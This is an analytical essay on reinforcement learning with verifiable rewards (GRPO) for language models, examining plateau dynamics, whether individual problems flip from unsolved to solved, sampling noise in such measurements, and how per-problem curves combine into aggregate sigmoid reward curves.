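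### On-policy sampling as the source of the slow start

The squared law is older than GRPO. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, a study from DeepMind, used it to explain plateaus in reinforcement learning generally. Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different action correct in each. J1 and J2 are the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations. Under gradient ascent on the total reward, the first changes at the speed

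2[J1(1−J1)]² − J1(1−J1)·J2(1−J2)

The first term is the squared law from above. It has a factor of 2 because two parameters affect each situation, its own and one that both situations share. The second term comes from the shared parameter, which favours one action over the other, helping one situation and hurting the other.

To find out what creates the plateau, Schaul and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the correct action every time. The interference remained, but the plateaus disappeared. This is because the push on the log-odds in supervised learning is proportional to 1−p, so it is strongest when the system is always wrong. In reinforcement learning the push is proportional to p(1−p), with the extra p because the system has to produce a success before it can learn from it. For a single problem starting at p = 0.0001, a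 push of 1−p takes about 7 units of time to raise p to 0.1 and another 13 to raise it to 0.9, so the rise takes longer than the plateau.

The second term of the equation concerns transfer between situations. If J1 is 0.05 and J2 is 0.5, the first term is 0.0045 and the second, which pulls J1 down, is 0.0119, so J1 falls while the system learns the other situation. This pull fades only when J2 is nearly perfect, and by then J1 may be so low that it faces a long plateau of its own. When such systems started at low performance, a fifth of the runs had a stretch when total performance rose by no more than 0.00001 per unit of time. With eight situations competing for the same parameters, the runs passed through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the last.

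Transfer between problems can therefore lengthen a plateau as well as shorten it. The two situations in the example always conflict by design. Mathematics problems may conflict much less because they share arithmetic, notation and habits of checking, but we can't tell from the equations whether they do.

### Models in which GRPO has no plateau

Two published analyses of GRPO lead to curves without a long slow start. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, let each update choose the best new set of answer probabilities, minus a penalty for moving away from the previous set. The log-odds then rise by an amount proportional to the weight that the method puts on the problem. For the leave-one-out method that weight is constant, so the curve is exactly logistic. For GRPO it is 1/√(p(1−p)), which is largest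 for the hardest problems, and the solve rate follows

dp/dt = √(p(1−p))

if we set their penalty constant to 1. The solution is a piece of a squared sine wave that reaches p = 1 in finite time. From p0 = 0.0001, it takes 0.6 units to reach 0.1 and another 1.9 to reach 0.9, so there is hardly any plateau.

The disagreement is about the size of the push, which is √(p(1−p)) under gradient ascent on z and 1/√(p(1−p)) under Heckel and colleagues' update. Their push is the reciprocal because their update can raise the log-odds of a rare answer as easily as those of a common one. The update also assumes infinitely many rollouts, so there is always a success to learn from.

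They drop that second assumption when they account for the amount of sampling needed. When p is small, the chance of at least one success among a few rollouts is proportional to p, so they stretch time by a factor of 1/p. GRPO's law becomes dp/dτ = p^(3/2)·√(1−p), where τ is the stretched time. From p0 = 0.0001, the climb to 0.1 now takes 194 units and the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes 5.3. The plateau returns and lasts almost as long as the 195 units in the two-outcome model with very large groups.

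A more general argument supports this. If all-wrong groups change nothing, the expected rise in z per visit is at most the chance of a mixed group, about Gp, times the largest rise one group can cause. If that largest rise is limited and the model learns the problem only from the problem's own groups, the plateau must last at least on the order of 1/(G·p0) visits, however the update rule uses a success.

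Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had earlier studied where GRPO with a KL penalty ends up. The penalty has strength β, and the reference model has solve rate p_ref. In terms of the log-odds z, Mroueh's recursion for each round of training is

new z = z_ref + 1/(β·√(p(1−p) + ε))

where z_ref is the log-odds at p_ref, p is the solve rate after the previous round and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With β = 1, ε = 0.00001 and p_ref = 0.01, a single round takes the solve rate from 0.01 to 0.996.

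Such a leap is possible because the analysis assumes that in each round the trainer knows p exactly and finds the best possible policy before sampling again. One round could therefore stand for a great many gradient steps. Mroueh proves that the recursion has a fixed point above p_ref, so GRPO amplifies success in the long run, but the proof gives little indication of how long that takes. It also applies only when p_ref is greater than zero. Rad and colleagues likewise find that a solve rate of exactly zero stays zero in their equations. A language model that can sample any token gives almost any answer some tiny probability, so in practice the problem is how long the first correct answer takes to appear. At p = 0.000001, with eight rollouts per visit, it takes 125,000 visits on average.

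### What the two-outcome model leaves out

A real solution is a chain of steps. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a problem with two steps, where p is now the probability of getting the first step right and q is the probability of getting the second right if the first was correct. The solve rate is pq. With groups of two, GRPO pushes up the log-odds of the first step by p(1−p)q and those of the second by pq(1−q). Both expressions contain the factor pq, so the model learns each step slowly while it rarely solves the whole problem. If p and q both start at 0.01, the solve rate starts at 0.0001 and these equations give a plateau of about 5,000 units. This is half as long as the plateau for a single step with the same starting solve rate, but it still grows like one over that rate.

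Chen, Li and colleagues compare this with a scheme that gives half credit for a correct first step. The first push then loses its factor q and becomes p(1−p), which is a hundred times stronger in the example. The second push weakens to p²q(1−q), because an attempt with only the first step right now scores higher than a completely wrong one, so the update also reinforces its wrong second step. Even so, two plateaus of roughly a hundred units each, first for one step and then for the other, replace the single plateau of 5,000 units. They prove that half credit leads to a higher solve rate after every iteration, but only when p and q both start at 0.5. In that case the model already solves the problem a quarter of the time and there is no long plateau to shorten, so the figures for 0.01 are an extrapolation from their equations.

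Rad and colleagues extend their model to many kinds of right and wrong answers. The total probability of a wrong answer still follows a single equation, but among the correct kinds, the one with the highest starting probability eventually displaces the others. The solve rate can therefore rise while the correct solutions become less varied.

**Noisy updates.** In the two-outcome model, every success pushes z in exactly the right direction. In a language model, a success is a long text that mixes useful reasoning with incidental wording and sometimes a lucky guess. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that the signal-to-noise ratio of a GRPO update rises with the number of successes in the group. When there is only one, there are no others to average out its peculiarities. The first success on a hard problem therefore produces a large update in an uncertain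 direction, and part of that update may not improve the solve rate.

**Checker errors.** Suppose the checker accepts one wrong answer in a hundred. On a problem with p = 0.0001, about a hundred wrong answers then earn a reward for every correct one. Rad and colleagues conclude that these errors slow learning but don't reverse it, provided the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards, accuracy switched from rising to falling near the point where the checker accepted right and wrong answers equally often. But the slowdown can be severe on hard problems. If we put the 1% error rate into their equations, learning at p = 0.0001 is about ten times slower than with a perfect checker.

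Momentum in the optimizer can also make a reward curve start slowly, because the updates take time to build up. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) describes the average reward as a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring in thick oil, which starts slowly because of inertia. The resulting curve fits the training rewards of three language models at two group sizes with an R² of at least 0.91. An S-shaped reward curve is therefore not enough to confirm the squared law or its GRPO version. However, inertia seems a poor explanation for a plateau of hundreds of steps, since common optimizer settings average the gradient over only about ten updates.

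*Predictable GRPO* also predicts that group size does not affect the average path, and its experiments on grade-school problems support this. This needn't conflict with the correction for small groups. At p = 0.5, a group of eight gives 93% of the large-group push, so a larger group would add little. At p = 0.001 it gives only 8%, so a test would need problems that hard to show the difference.

The largest omission so far is transfer from the other problems in the dataset. Suppose updates on those problems raise this problem's z by a steady 0.02 per step, whatever its solve rate, and its own groups add nothing. This is the constant push of the logistic curve. A problem at p0 = 0.001 would reach 0.1 in about 235 steps, and one at 0.0001 in about 350, even if the trainer never sampled a success on either. The wait now grows with the logarithm of 1/p0 instead of 1/p0 itself, so very hard problems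 lag only slightly behind hard ones. But the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 then takes 220 steps, almost as long as the first problem's plateau, which is too gradual to call a flip. For a steep rise after a long plateau, transfer would have to speed up along the way, or the problem's own groups would have to provide most of the push once they contained successes often enough.

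## Do single problems really flip in training runs?

The two-outcome model predicts that a problem's solve rate stays near zero for a long time, rises quickly through the middle and slows down again near one. To check this on a real run, a team has to test the same problems many times, with enough attempts each time to tell a solve rate of 0.05 from one of 0.2. Three studies come close to this, and they support the predicted fast rise in the middle much more strongly than the idea that one success sets off a lasting flip.

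### Labels that change by chance

The simplest way to detect a flip is to label each problem as solved or unsolved and check whether the label changes. Zhu and colleagues call a problem solved if at least one of a fixed number of attempts is correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with seven billion parameters, on their fixed set of 1,024 problems. From the step at which most problems changed from unsolved to solved, they continued the training in two ways that differed only in the random sampling, and labelled each problem using 64 attempts. In one continuation, 120 training problems became solved and 116 became unsolved. In the other, about 118 became solved and about 103 became unsolved. All four counts are averages over three runs.

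If single problems flipped to solved and stayed there, far more problems should change from unsolved to solved than the reverse. Here the net gain was only 4 problems out of 1,024 in one continuation and 15 in the other. With more than 200 changes in total, a single run could easily show an imbalance of 15 by chance.

Chance can produce most of these changes without any learning. A problem with p = 0.01 has a 47% chance (1 − 0.99^64) of at least one success in 64 attempts. If we label such a problem twice, the labels disagree half the time, and the disagreements are equally likely to look like progress or forgetting.

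| Solve rate p | Labelled solved, 8 attempts | Two labels disagree | Labelled solved, 64 attempts | Two labels disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 14% | 47% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 45% | 96% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 49% | 99.9% | 0.2% |

More attempts only move the flicker to harder problems, and a training set for reasoning models usually has plenty of those. Suppose the 1,024 solve rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.002 to 1. Their mean would be 0.16, which fits Zhu and colleagues' remark that the model starts below 0.2 on this collection. Even if none of the solve rates changed, there would then be about 95 changes in each direction, not far from the observed 103 to 120.

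The same study includes a smaller programming experiment, in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct attempted the same 512 problems eight times each at five consecutive steps. Between 18 and 25 problems went from unsolved to solved at each transition. The paper doesn't list how many went from solved to unsolved, but we can calculate most of these numbers from its other counts. At the first step, 153 problems were unsolved, and 20 of them were solved at the second. That left 133, but the second step had 155 unsolved problems, so 22 others must have become unsolved. Over the first three transitions, 58 problems became solved and 68 became unsolved.

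The time to first positive has a similar weakness. Counted over three steps, its mean was 1.21 steps in one continuation and 1.23 in the other, so at least three quarters of the problems must have had a correct rollout at the first check. The record covers problems that the model could already solve now and then, and three steps are far too few to show a wait of hundreds of steps.

Zhu and colleagues also found that, on problems that later changed to solved, the model was more uncertain near the start of its wrong answers than on problems that stayed unsolved. They take this as a sign that some failures are close to a solution, and they build a training method on it. But the flicker suggests that early uncertainty may simply go with a higher existing solve rate. Problems with p = 0.01 change label much more often than problems with p = 0.0001, so the group that "became solved" will contain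 more of the easier problems even if nobody trains the model. Early uncertainty was also a weak indicator in the programming experiment. Given one problem of each kind, it identified the one about to be solved 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The labels are just as unstable when they come from comparing models before and after a whole training run. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared released reasoning models with the models they were trained from, using eight attempts per problem. Across eighteen such pairs and 300 physics problems, only the trained model found a correct answer in 392 cases, and only the starting model did in 457. Yang then checked 121 cases in which the trained model had succeeded and the starting model had finished all eight attempts but got every one wrong. Given 56 more attempts at each, the starting models solved 87 of the 121.

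A stricter test for flips in the same data requires at least four correct attempts out of eight where there had been none. Across twenty pairs of models and two test sets, physics and the MATH-500 competition problems, 57 of 2,454 cases (2.3%) pass this test, and 18 cases went in the opposite direction. Some of the 57 are doubtful, because when Yang read 26 such cases, about three fifths turned out to be differences in how the answer was written, such as grams instead of milligrams. These were test problems, so the count measures how rarely training on other problems flips a problem the model had been failing, not what happens to a problem the model trains on repeatedly.

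### 1,495 problems followed through a whole run

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, kept the estimated solve rates rather than reducing them to labels, which discard most of the information in a set of attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, on GSM8K with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They picked 1,495 of the 7,473 training problems, with the same spread of difficulty as the full set, and tested the model on each problem with 32 attempts at each of 14 checkpoints, or about 670,000 attempts in total. The training itself needed only about 60,000, if its groups had eight rollouts.

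The mean solve rate rose from 0.655 to 0.798, but 53% of the problems reversed direction at least once and 37% at least twice, ignoring changes smaller than 0.125 between checkpoints. When changes smaller than 0.25 were ignored, only 5% reversed. Li and colleagues conclude that difficulty changes substantially and non-monotonically during training.

The drop from 53% to 5% suggests that sampling noise produced most of the reversals. An estimate from 32 attempts has a standard deviation of 0.088 when p is 0.5, so the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of 0.125, which is exactly the threshold the paper uses. Each problem has 13 differences, so there are many opportunities for one large rise and one large fall to occur by chance. The table gives approximate probabilities of at least one reversal for a problem whose true solve rate never changes.

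| True solve rate | Reversal at threshold 0.125 | Reversal at threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 48% | under 1% |
| 0.95 | 13% | close to 0 |

In an invented set of problems, a fifth have a solve rate of 0.5, two fifths have 0.8 and two fifths have 0.95. The mean solve rate is 0.80, about the same as at the last checkpoint. Chance alone would make 56% of these problems reverse at the lower threshold and 5% at the higher one. A different mix would give somewhat different figures, but noise is enough to explain the reported reversals.

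Solve rates look much less erratic if we compare only the first and last checkpoints. The average change was 0.158 if we ignore direction and 0.142 if we count falls as negative. Averaged over all problems, rises therefore account for 0.150 and falls for only 0.008. About 95% of the movement was upward, and noise in the estimates probably accounts for part of the rest.

The curves also vary too little for flips. A rise from below 0.1 to above 0.9 spans at least 0.8, but only 29% of the tracked problems spanned at least 0.375 between their lowest and highest estimates. Noise alone would typically make 14 estimates of a constant 0.5 solve rate span 0.3. However, GSM8K was poorly suited to finding flips with this model. The model already solved the average problem two times out of three before training, so few problems started on a low plateau.

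The run also matters for the first-success claim because it seems to have visited each training problem only once. Its last checkpoint is step 7,473, which is also the number of training problems, so the trainer seems to have taken one problem per step. A tracked problem could therefore contribute at most one group of attempts, and almost all of the 0.14 rise must have come from training on other problems.

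### The middle moves fastest

A second run in the same paper shows how transfer affects problems of different difficulty. Li and colleagues ordered the training problems from easy to hard by their starting solve rates. At six points, they tested the model on the next 500 problems, which it had not yet trained on.

| Training step | Mean solve rate before training | Mean solve rate at this step | Gain |
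|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.953 | 0.980 | 0.027 |
| 2,500 | 0.852 | 0.942 | 0.090 |
| 3,500 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.086 |
| 4,500 | 0.610 | 0.728 | 0.118 |
| 5,500 | 0.399 | 0.557 | 0.159 |
| 6,500 | 0.136 | 0.154 | 0.019 |

The largest gain is at a starting rate of 0.4, and the gains are small at both ends. Each row comes from a different point in training, so the differences don't reflect difficulty alone. But extra training can't explain the small gain in the last row, because those problems had 1,000 more training steps than the ones above them and gained about an eighth as much.

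These problems had contributed no groups, so their own groups can't have caused this pattern. A given change in log-odds moves a solve rate most when the rate is near one half, whether the change comes from the problem's own successes or from updates on other problems. The two-outcome model therefore predicts fast gains at middling solve rates, but such gains are not evidence that a problem's own successes drive its improvement.

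Transfer from other problems also seems to have helped the hardest problems less. If the last group's log-odds had risen as much as those of the group above it, its solve rate would have reached 0.23 instead of 0.154. This gap would appear if transfer got stronger as a problem became easier, but not if it were equally strong at every difficulty. Such strengthening would also make plateaus longer and the rises after them steeper.

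Yang measured gains by difficulty in his own run, training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an eight-billion-parameter model that writes long chains of reasoning, on physics problems with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO. The main run had 60 updates, each on 96 problems with 16 attempts per problem. If the model had solved a problem between one and six times out of eight, its solve rate was 0.16 to 0.18 higher by the next visit. At the two ends of the range, the gains were 0.05 and 0.02. At about 0.17 per visit, a problem needs four or five visits to go from one success in eight to seven, so the rise is quick but gradual.

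Yang describes the gains as following p(1−p), which is right at the ends but not in the middle. Under GRPO's law, the rise at p = 0.5 is about 3.5 times as fast as at p = 0.125, but the measured gains are nearly equal from one success in eight to six in eight. Regression to the mean could flatten the gains like this. Some problems with one success in eight were easier than that result suggests and had an unlucky group, so their next result would improve without any training. The same effect may account for the small gain at the hard end, since the model often fails all eight attempts at a problem with p = 0.05 and then averages 0.05 at the next visit even if it has learned nothing.

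The shape of the profile should also depend on the training objective. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a method that trains only on mixed groups and gives the correct attempts their largest total weight when only one attempt is correct. In the low-temperature limit, that weight works out to 0.33 for one success in eight attempts, the same as in GRPO. At four successes it falls to 0.19, while GRPO's weight rises to 0.5. This method should therefore shift the fastest gains towards harder problems if a problem's own groups drive its gains, but the choice of method should matter less if transfer drives them.

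### Learning to finish in time

An attempt that reaches the token limit before giving an answer scores zero, however good its reasoning. In Yang's run, the model often hit the limit of about 12,000 tokens. On 87 hard problems he kept out of training, the model finished 39% of its attempts at the start and 69% after 60 updates, and its average score rose from 0.16 to 0.26. It got 38% of its finished attempts right both before and after training, so almost all of the improvement came from giving an answer in time.

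Here the model had mostly learned to hesitate less, writing words like "wait" and "actually" about half as often as before. This habit transfers easily because it helps on every problem that runs close to the limit, whatever the physics. In a reward log, a problem that the model used to reason about correctly but too slowly would look the same as one it had just learned to solve.

The main run also gives some evidence about what comes before a first success. Yang looked at 160 training problems that the model had not solved in the first 30 updates, and 75 of them earned some reward in the next 30. The original model solved only 5.6% of these problems at least once in eight attempts, which by his figures would rise to about 9% with a group of 16. Problems came up about twice in the 60 updates, so most of the 160 probably had one group, or perhaps two, in the last 30. If the model had not improved,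 we would expect about 15 to 23 problems to earn a reward instead of 75.

The model had no successes on these problems to learn from, so their solve rates must have risen through transfer from other problems before the first correct attempt. For most of the 75, the first success resulted from learning already under way, which is the possibility raised at the outset against the first-success claim. The reward in this run gave partial credit for problems with several answers, so "earned some reward" is a slightly looser test than a full solution.

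Finishing more attempts accounts for between 29% and 71% of the later gain on the 75 problems, depending on how the gain is split. The score is the share of attempts that finish multiplied by the share of finished attempts that are right. Both shares rose on these problems, and part of the gain exists only because they rose together. Yang's main method attributes this joint part to finishing, which gives 71%. Splitting it evenly gives 50%, and attributing it to accuracy gives 29%. Under all three methods, the model also became more accurate on the problems it was rewarded for, unlike on the 87 it never trained on.

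### Sixty hard problems, trained again and again

A smaller run in the same paper comes closest to testing repeated practice directly. Yang trained a model only on 60 hard physics problems, returning to each one every two or three updates and sampling 64 attempts each time. In a separate test with eight attempts, the mean solve rate rose from 0.10 before training to 0.28 afterward.

| Visit | Successes per 64 attempts | GRPO law | Steady push on the log-odds |
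|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 12.9 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| 11 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

The last two columns show predictions that treat the 60 problems as a single problem, with the starting point and speed set from the first and last measurements. Both predicted curves bend upwards, like the measured one, and they are too similar to tell apart with these data. At the sixth visit, the measured count is about one success below both predictions, which is more than sampling error would normally produce. A mix of problems with different starting solve rates could make the average bend more sharply, because solve rates on the easier ones would climb first.

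The solve rate rose only from 0.11 to 0.24, even though the model made an average of roughly 110 correct attempts per problem across all visits. Near the end of the run it was rising by about 0.02 per visit, compared with 0.16 or more for problems at similar solve rates in Yang's gains by difficulty. If those gains come from the main run, they include the effect of dozens of updates on other problems between visits, which would explain most of the gap. Learning to finish in time may account for much of that gap.

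Yang concludes that training teaches the model to repeat a success it has sampled, but only on that problem. The model's success rate did not change on the other 293 hard problems, which this run did not revisit. But the two sets differed from the start, which weakens the comparison. Yang chose the 60 revisited problems because the model had fully solved each of them at least once in 32 attempts, and it had solved none of the 293. Even if transfer had raised the log-odds of solving an unvisited problem as much as training raised them for the 60, a problem with a success probability of 0.005 would have reached only 0.017. Yang also notes that the result doesn't rule out transfer to problems that the model sometimes solves.

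The 87 held-out problems are a better comparison because the model scored about 0.32 on them with a limit of 16,000 tokens, which left plenty of room to improve. That score did not change either. So training on 60 problems for 30 updates helped on those problems and had no visible effect elsewhere, whereas nearly all the improvement in the GSM8K run was transfer. Grade-school word problems probably share far more solution steps than these physics problems do, and the GSM8K model also trained on over a hundred times as many problems.

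The averages in the table don't show whether any of the 60 problems flipped. If nine of them had gone from 0.1 to 0.95 and the other 51 hadn't changed, the mean would have risen by the same amount as if all 60 had improved a little. Yang's records could be used to distinguish the two cases because they include 64 attempts at each visit, so a problem at 0.95 would produce about 61 successes and one at 0.24 about 15. Separate curves for the 60 problems would be the most direct evidence available on the second claim.

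So far, the evidence supports the middle part of that claim, that solve rates rise fastest when they are neither very low nor very high. This holds in both grade-school mathematics and physics, with or without training on the problem's own groups. The evidence that problems flip cleanly from unsolved to solved and stay solved is much weaker, since most of the recorded flips could be chance. The third claim, that the first sampled success starts the rise, has the least support. Most of the 75 problems in the physics run must have improved before their first success, and the 60 practised problems needed many successes to improve modestly.

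## How do many problem curves add up to one reward curve?

Suppose for now that problems do not affect one another. Each then follows its own curve from its own starting point, and the aggregate curve is simply their average. If a share w(p0) of the problems starts at solve rate p0, the mean reward at time t is

R(t) = Σ w(p0) · p(t; p0)

Here p(t; p0) is the solve rate at time t of a problem that started at p0, and the sum runs over all the starting rates in the dataset.

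GRPO's law for large groups makes this average easy to work out. With c = 1, solving the earlier formula for p gives

p(t) = ½ · [1 + (t − T)/√(16 + (t − T)²)]

where T is the problem's flip time:

T = 2(1 − 2p0)/√(p0(1 − p0))

A problem's starting rate affects only T, so every problem follows the same curve, shifted earlier or later. The mix of difficulties therefore affects the average reward only by setting when each problem flips, and the average rises fastest when the most problems are flipping at once.

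### The bunching rule

The average curve can never rise faster than the curve for a single problem. Each flip takes about 11 units here, and the average rises almost as fast only if the flip times are spread over a shorter span than that. If they are spread evenly over 100 units, the average takes roughly 100 units to climb, however abrupt each flip is.

This condition tightly restricts the starting rates. For flips centred on time 63, the rates must all lie between about 0.00085 and 0.0012. Around p0 = 0.0001, where the flip time is 200, they can differ by only about 11%. At p0 = 0.01 they can differ by a factor of nearly three, but then the plateau is only about as long as the rise.

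We could relax the rule and accept any rise that is short compared with the plateau before it. For small p0, the flip time is about 2/√p0, so if the starting rates differ by a factor of four, the last problem takes twice as long to flip as the first, and the rise lasts at least as long as the plateau. If they differ by a factor of 1.5, the rise lasts about a fifth as long as the plateau, plus the width of one flip. The condition is stricter with groups of eight, because the plateau length then grows like 1/p0, and the same factor of 1.5 makes the rise half as long as the plateau.

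Ordinary collections of math problems probably vary much more than this, so a sharp jump on such a collection would suggest that something affected many problems at once.

### Three datasets

The table applies the formula to three invented datasets. In the first, every problem starts at 0.001. In the second, the starting rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 0.5, so there are as many problems between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. In the third, 60% of the problems start at 0.3 and 40% at 0.0005.

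| Time | Mean reward, all at 0.001 | Mean reward, evenly spread | Mean reward, 60% at 0.3 and 40% at 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 0.007 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 70 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 80 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first dataset, all the problems flip at time 63. The average reward stays under 1% until after time 40, then rises from 10% to 90% between times 58 and 68, as sharply as the curve for a single problem.

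The second dataset has flip times from 0 to 200, with a median of 23.5, and its average never jumps. Instead it rises by about 0.16 each time the training time doubles. Once the first few units have passed, it closely follows

R(t) ≈ 0.235 · ln t − 0.24

which is a straight line if time is on a logarithmic axis. This happens because the flip time is a power of p0, so spreading the problems evenly in log p0 also spreads the later flips almost evenly in log time. With small groups the power changes, and the line has about half the slope but is still straight.

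The third dataset produces two steps. The easier problems flip at time 1.7 and lift the average to nearly 0.6, where it stays until the harder problems flip together at time 89. Someone watching a real run like this could easily conclude at time 70 that training had finished. The harder problems follow the same equation from the start, even though the second step looks like a sudden new ability.

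### What luck does to the jump

In real training, a problem can't flip until the model samples successes on it, and the timing of those successes is random. Two problems with the same p0 will therefore flip at different times, which spreads out the flip times even in a uniform dataset.

How much they spread depends on δ, the amount by which one mixed group raises a problem's log-odds. While p is low, the average wait for the next mixed group is about 1/(Gp) visits. Each mixed group multiplies p by about e^δ, so each wait is shorter than the one before by that factor. Adding up the means and variances of all these waits gives the standard deviation of the flip time as a fraction of its mean:

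√tanh(δ/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x), is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. The spread is 7% of the mean for δ = 0.01, 22% for δ = 0.1, 40% for δ = 0.33 and 96% for δ = 3.3.

At δ = 0.01, a uniform dataset still gives a sharp jump, because each problem needs hundreds of successes and the randomness in their timing averages out. At δ = 3.3, the first success produces most of a problem's improvement, and the jump disappears. In the extreme case, each problem flips at its first success, and the mean reward after t visits to each problem is 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average wait for that success. This curve is steepest at the start. With p0 = 0.001 and groups of eight, m is 125 visits. A tenth of the problems have flipped after 13 visits, half after 87 and nine tenths after 288. The average has neither a plateau nor a jump, even though every problem flips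 abruptly and all of them start at the same solve rate.

So if a lucky first success sets off each flip, a sharp jump in the average is unlikely, at least when there are many independent problems. A jump is more likely with slow accumulation on very similar problems, or with a shared cause.

In Yang's run on 60 hard physics problems, the log-odds of the mean solve rate rose by about 0.95 over ten groups, which suggests a δ of roughly 0.1 per group. If δ were the same for problems on a long plateau, luck alone would make the average curve's rise last a little over half as long as the plateau. But Yang's groups had 64 attempts each, and a group with a single success probably raises the solve rate less reliably.

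With few problems, chance alone can make the combined curve rise in steps rather than smoothly. Suppose five of the 30 AIME problems go from unsolved to solved at random times during a run with ten equally spaced tests. There is a 70% chance that at least two of these changes fall between the same two tests, which would raise accuracy by 6.7 points or more at once.

### What the average leaves out

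Two models can have the same average and differ in which problems they solve. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) used GRPO to train two versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH, whose problems come in five levels of difficulty. One version trained on all five levels and the other on only the three easiest. They ended with almost identical accuracy, 47.0% and 46.9%. But the version trained on all levels was better at level 1, with 75.8% against 70.9%, while the other was better at level 4, with 38.1% against 36.7%. The gap at level 4 could easily be chance, since each model gave only one answer per problem.

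The mix of difficulties also depends on the model. In the same study, the half-billion-parameter model finished at about 20% on the test where a larger model from the same family reached 47%. A problem that has a long plateau for one model may be easy for another, so the same dataset can produce a smooth reward curve with one model and a late jump with the other.

How sudden the improvement looks also depends on the measure. Pass@k needs only one success in k attempts, so it rises at solve rates too low to change the mean reward much. In the dataset where every problem starts at a solve rate of 0.001, pass@64 climbs from 0.1 at time 14 to 0.9 at time 53, while the mean reward is still below 3% at time 50. The apparent jump in mean reward therefore comes after most of the gradual rise in pass@64.

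Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, prove that when N is large, the difference in average pass@N between two models depends mainly on problems with solve rates of around 1/N or less. Training Qwen3-14B on mathematics raised its single-attempt accuracy on BoxNet, a planning task, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On the 2024 AIME, the same training raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered pass@1024, so mean reward can rise while some rarely solved problems get harder for the model.

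### Sigmoid fits to large runs

The best-documented aggregate curves come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. Every 100 steps they tested the model on 1,000 mathematics problems with 16 attempts each. To these averages they fitted

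R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

where C is the computing used so far, R0 is the starting reward and A is the ceiling. Half of the total gain has happened by Cmid, and B sets how steep the curve is. On a logarithmic axis for C, the curve is a sigmoid.

The formula predicts later results well. For an eight-billion-parameter model, a fit to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the model's later results, up to 100,000 GPU-hours, closely followed the fitted curve. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, but the actual results levelled off near 0.65.

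These curves are only mildly S-shaped. The fitted B for that run is 1.70, so compute must increase about 13-fold for the gain to rise from 10% to 90% of its total. The uniform dataset at p0 = 0.001 makes the same climb with only an 18% increase in training time, which would require a B of about 26.

The fits also provide little evidence about early plateaus. Khatri and colleagues leave out roughly the first pass through the data because reward rises quickly and almost linearly during that period, before it settles into the sigmoid. Their models had already trained on worked reasoning, so they could presumably solve many of the problems some of the time from the start. Including the early part changes the fitted values only slightly for this stable run.

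Problems that learn independently can reproduce the sigmoid if they have the right mix of difficulties. If flips are short compared with the run, the mean reward at C depends on how many problems have flipped by then. We can convert those flip times into starting rates using the GRPO law for large groups. For B = 1.70, the starting rates of the problems that flip have to follow a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, with the easiest tenth starting at least 176 times higher than the hardest tenth. Under the law for small groups, a factor of 13 is enough. Both spreads are believable, so we can't tell from the fitted curve which law applies, let alone whether problems learn independently.

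The problems can't be independent in these runs. The 1,000 test problems were held out of training, so their solve rates could change only through transfer from other problems. Even so, a mathematical model that assumes no transfer can match the shape of the curve.

### Two laws that fit the same run

Cheng and colleagues compared the sigmoid with a simpler law, in which reward rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing:

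R(C) = R0 + b · log(C/Cref)

Here b is the slope, and R0 is now the reward at a reference amount of compute, Cref. They trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 math problems and, in a second run, on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Over the first 200 steps, both laws fit the test results almost equally well, with an average R² (the share of the variation in the results that a curve accounts for) above 0.99.

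The two laws diverge only later in training, because only the sigmoid levels off. When Cheng and colleagues continued training to step 350, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included coding flattened out as the sigmoid predicted. A near-perfect fit to the first 200 steps therefore did not show which law would hold for the next 150. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

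They also derive both laws mathematically, from a model in which training raises the probability of choosing a valid strategy. In the derivation, training on a single problem affects the test problems through features they share with it. The evenly spread dataset above gives the same straight line from many training problems of different difficulty, with no transfer between them.

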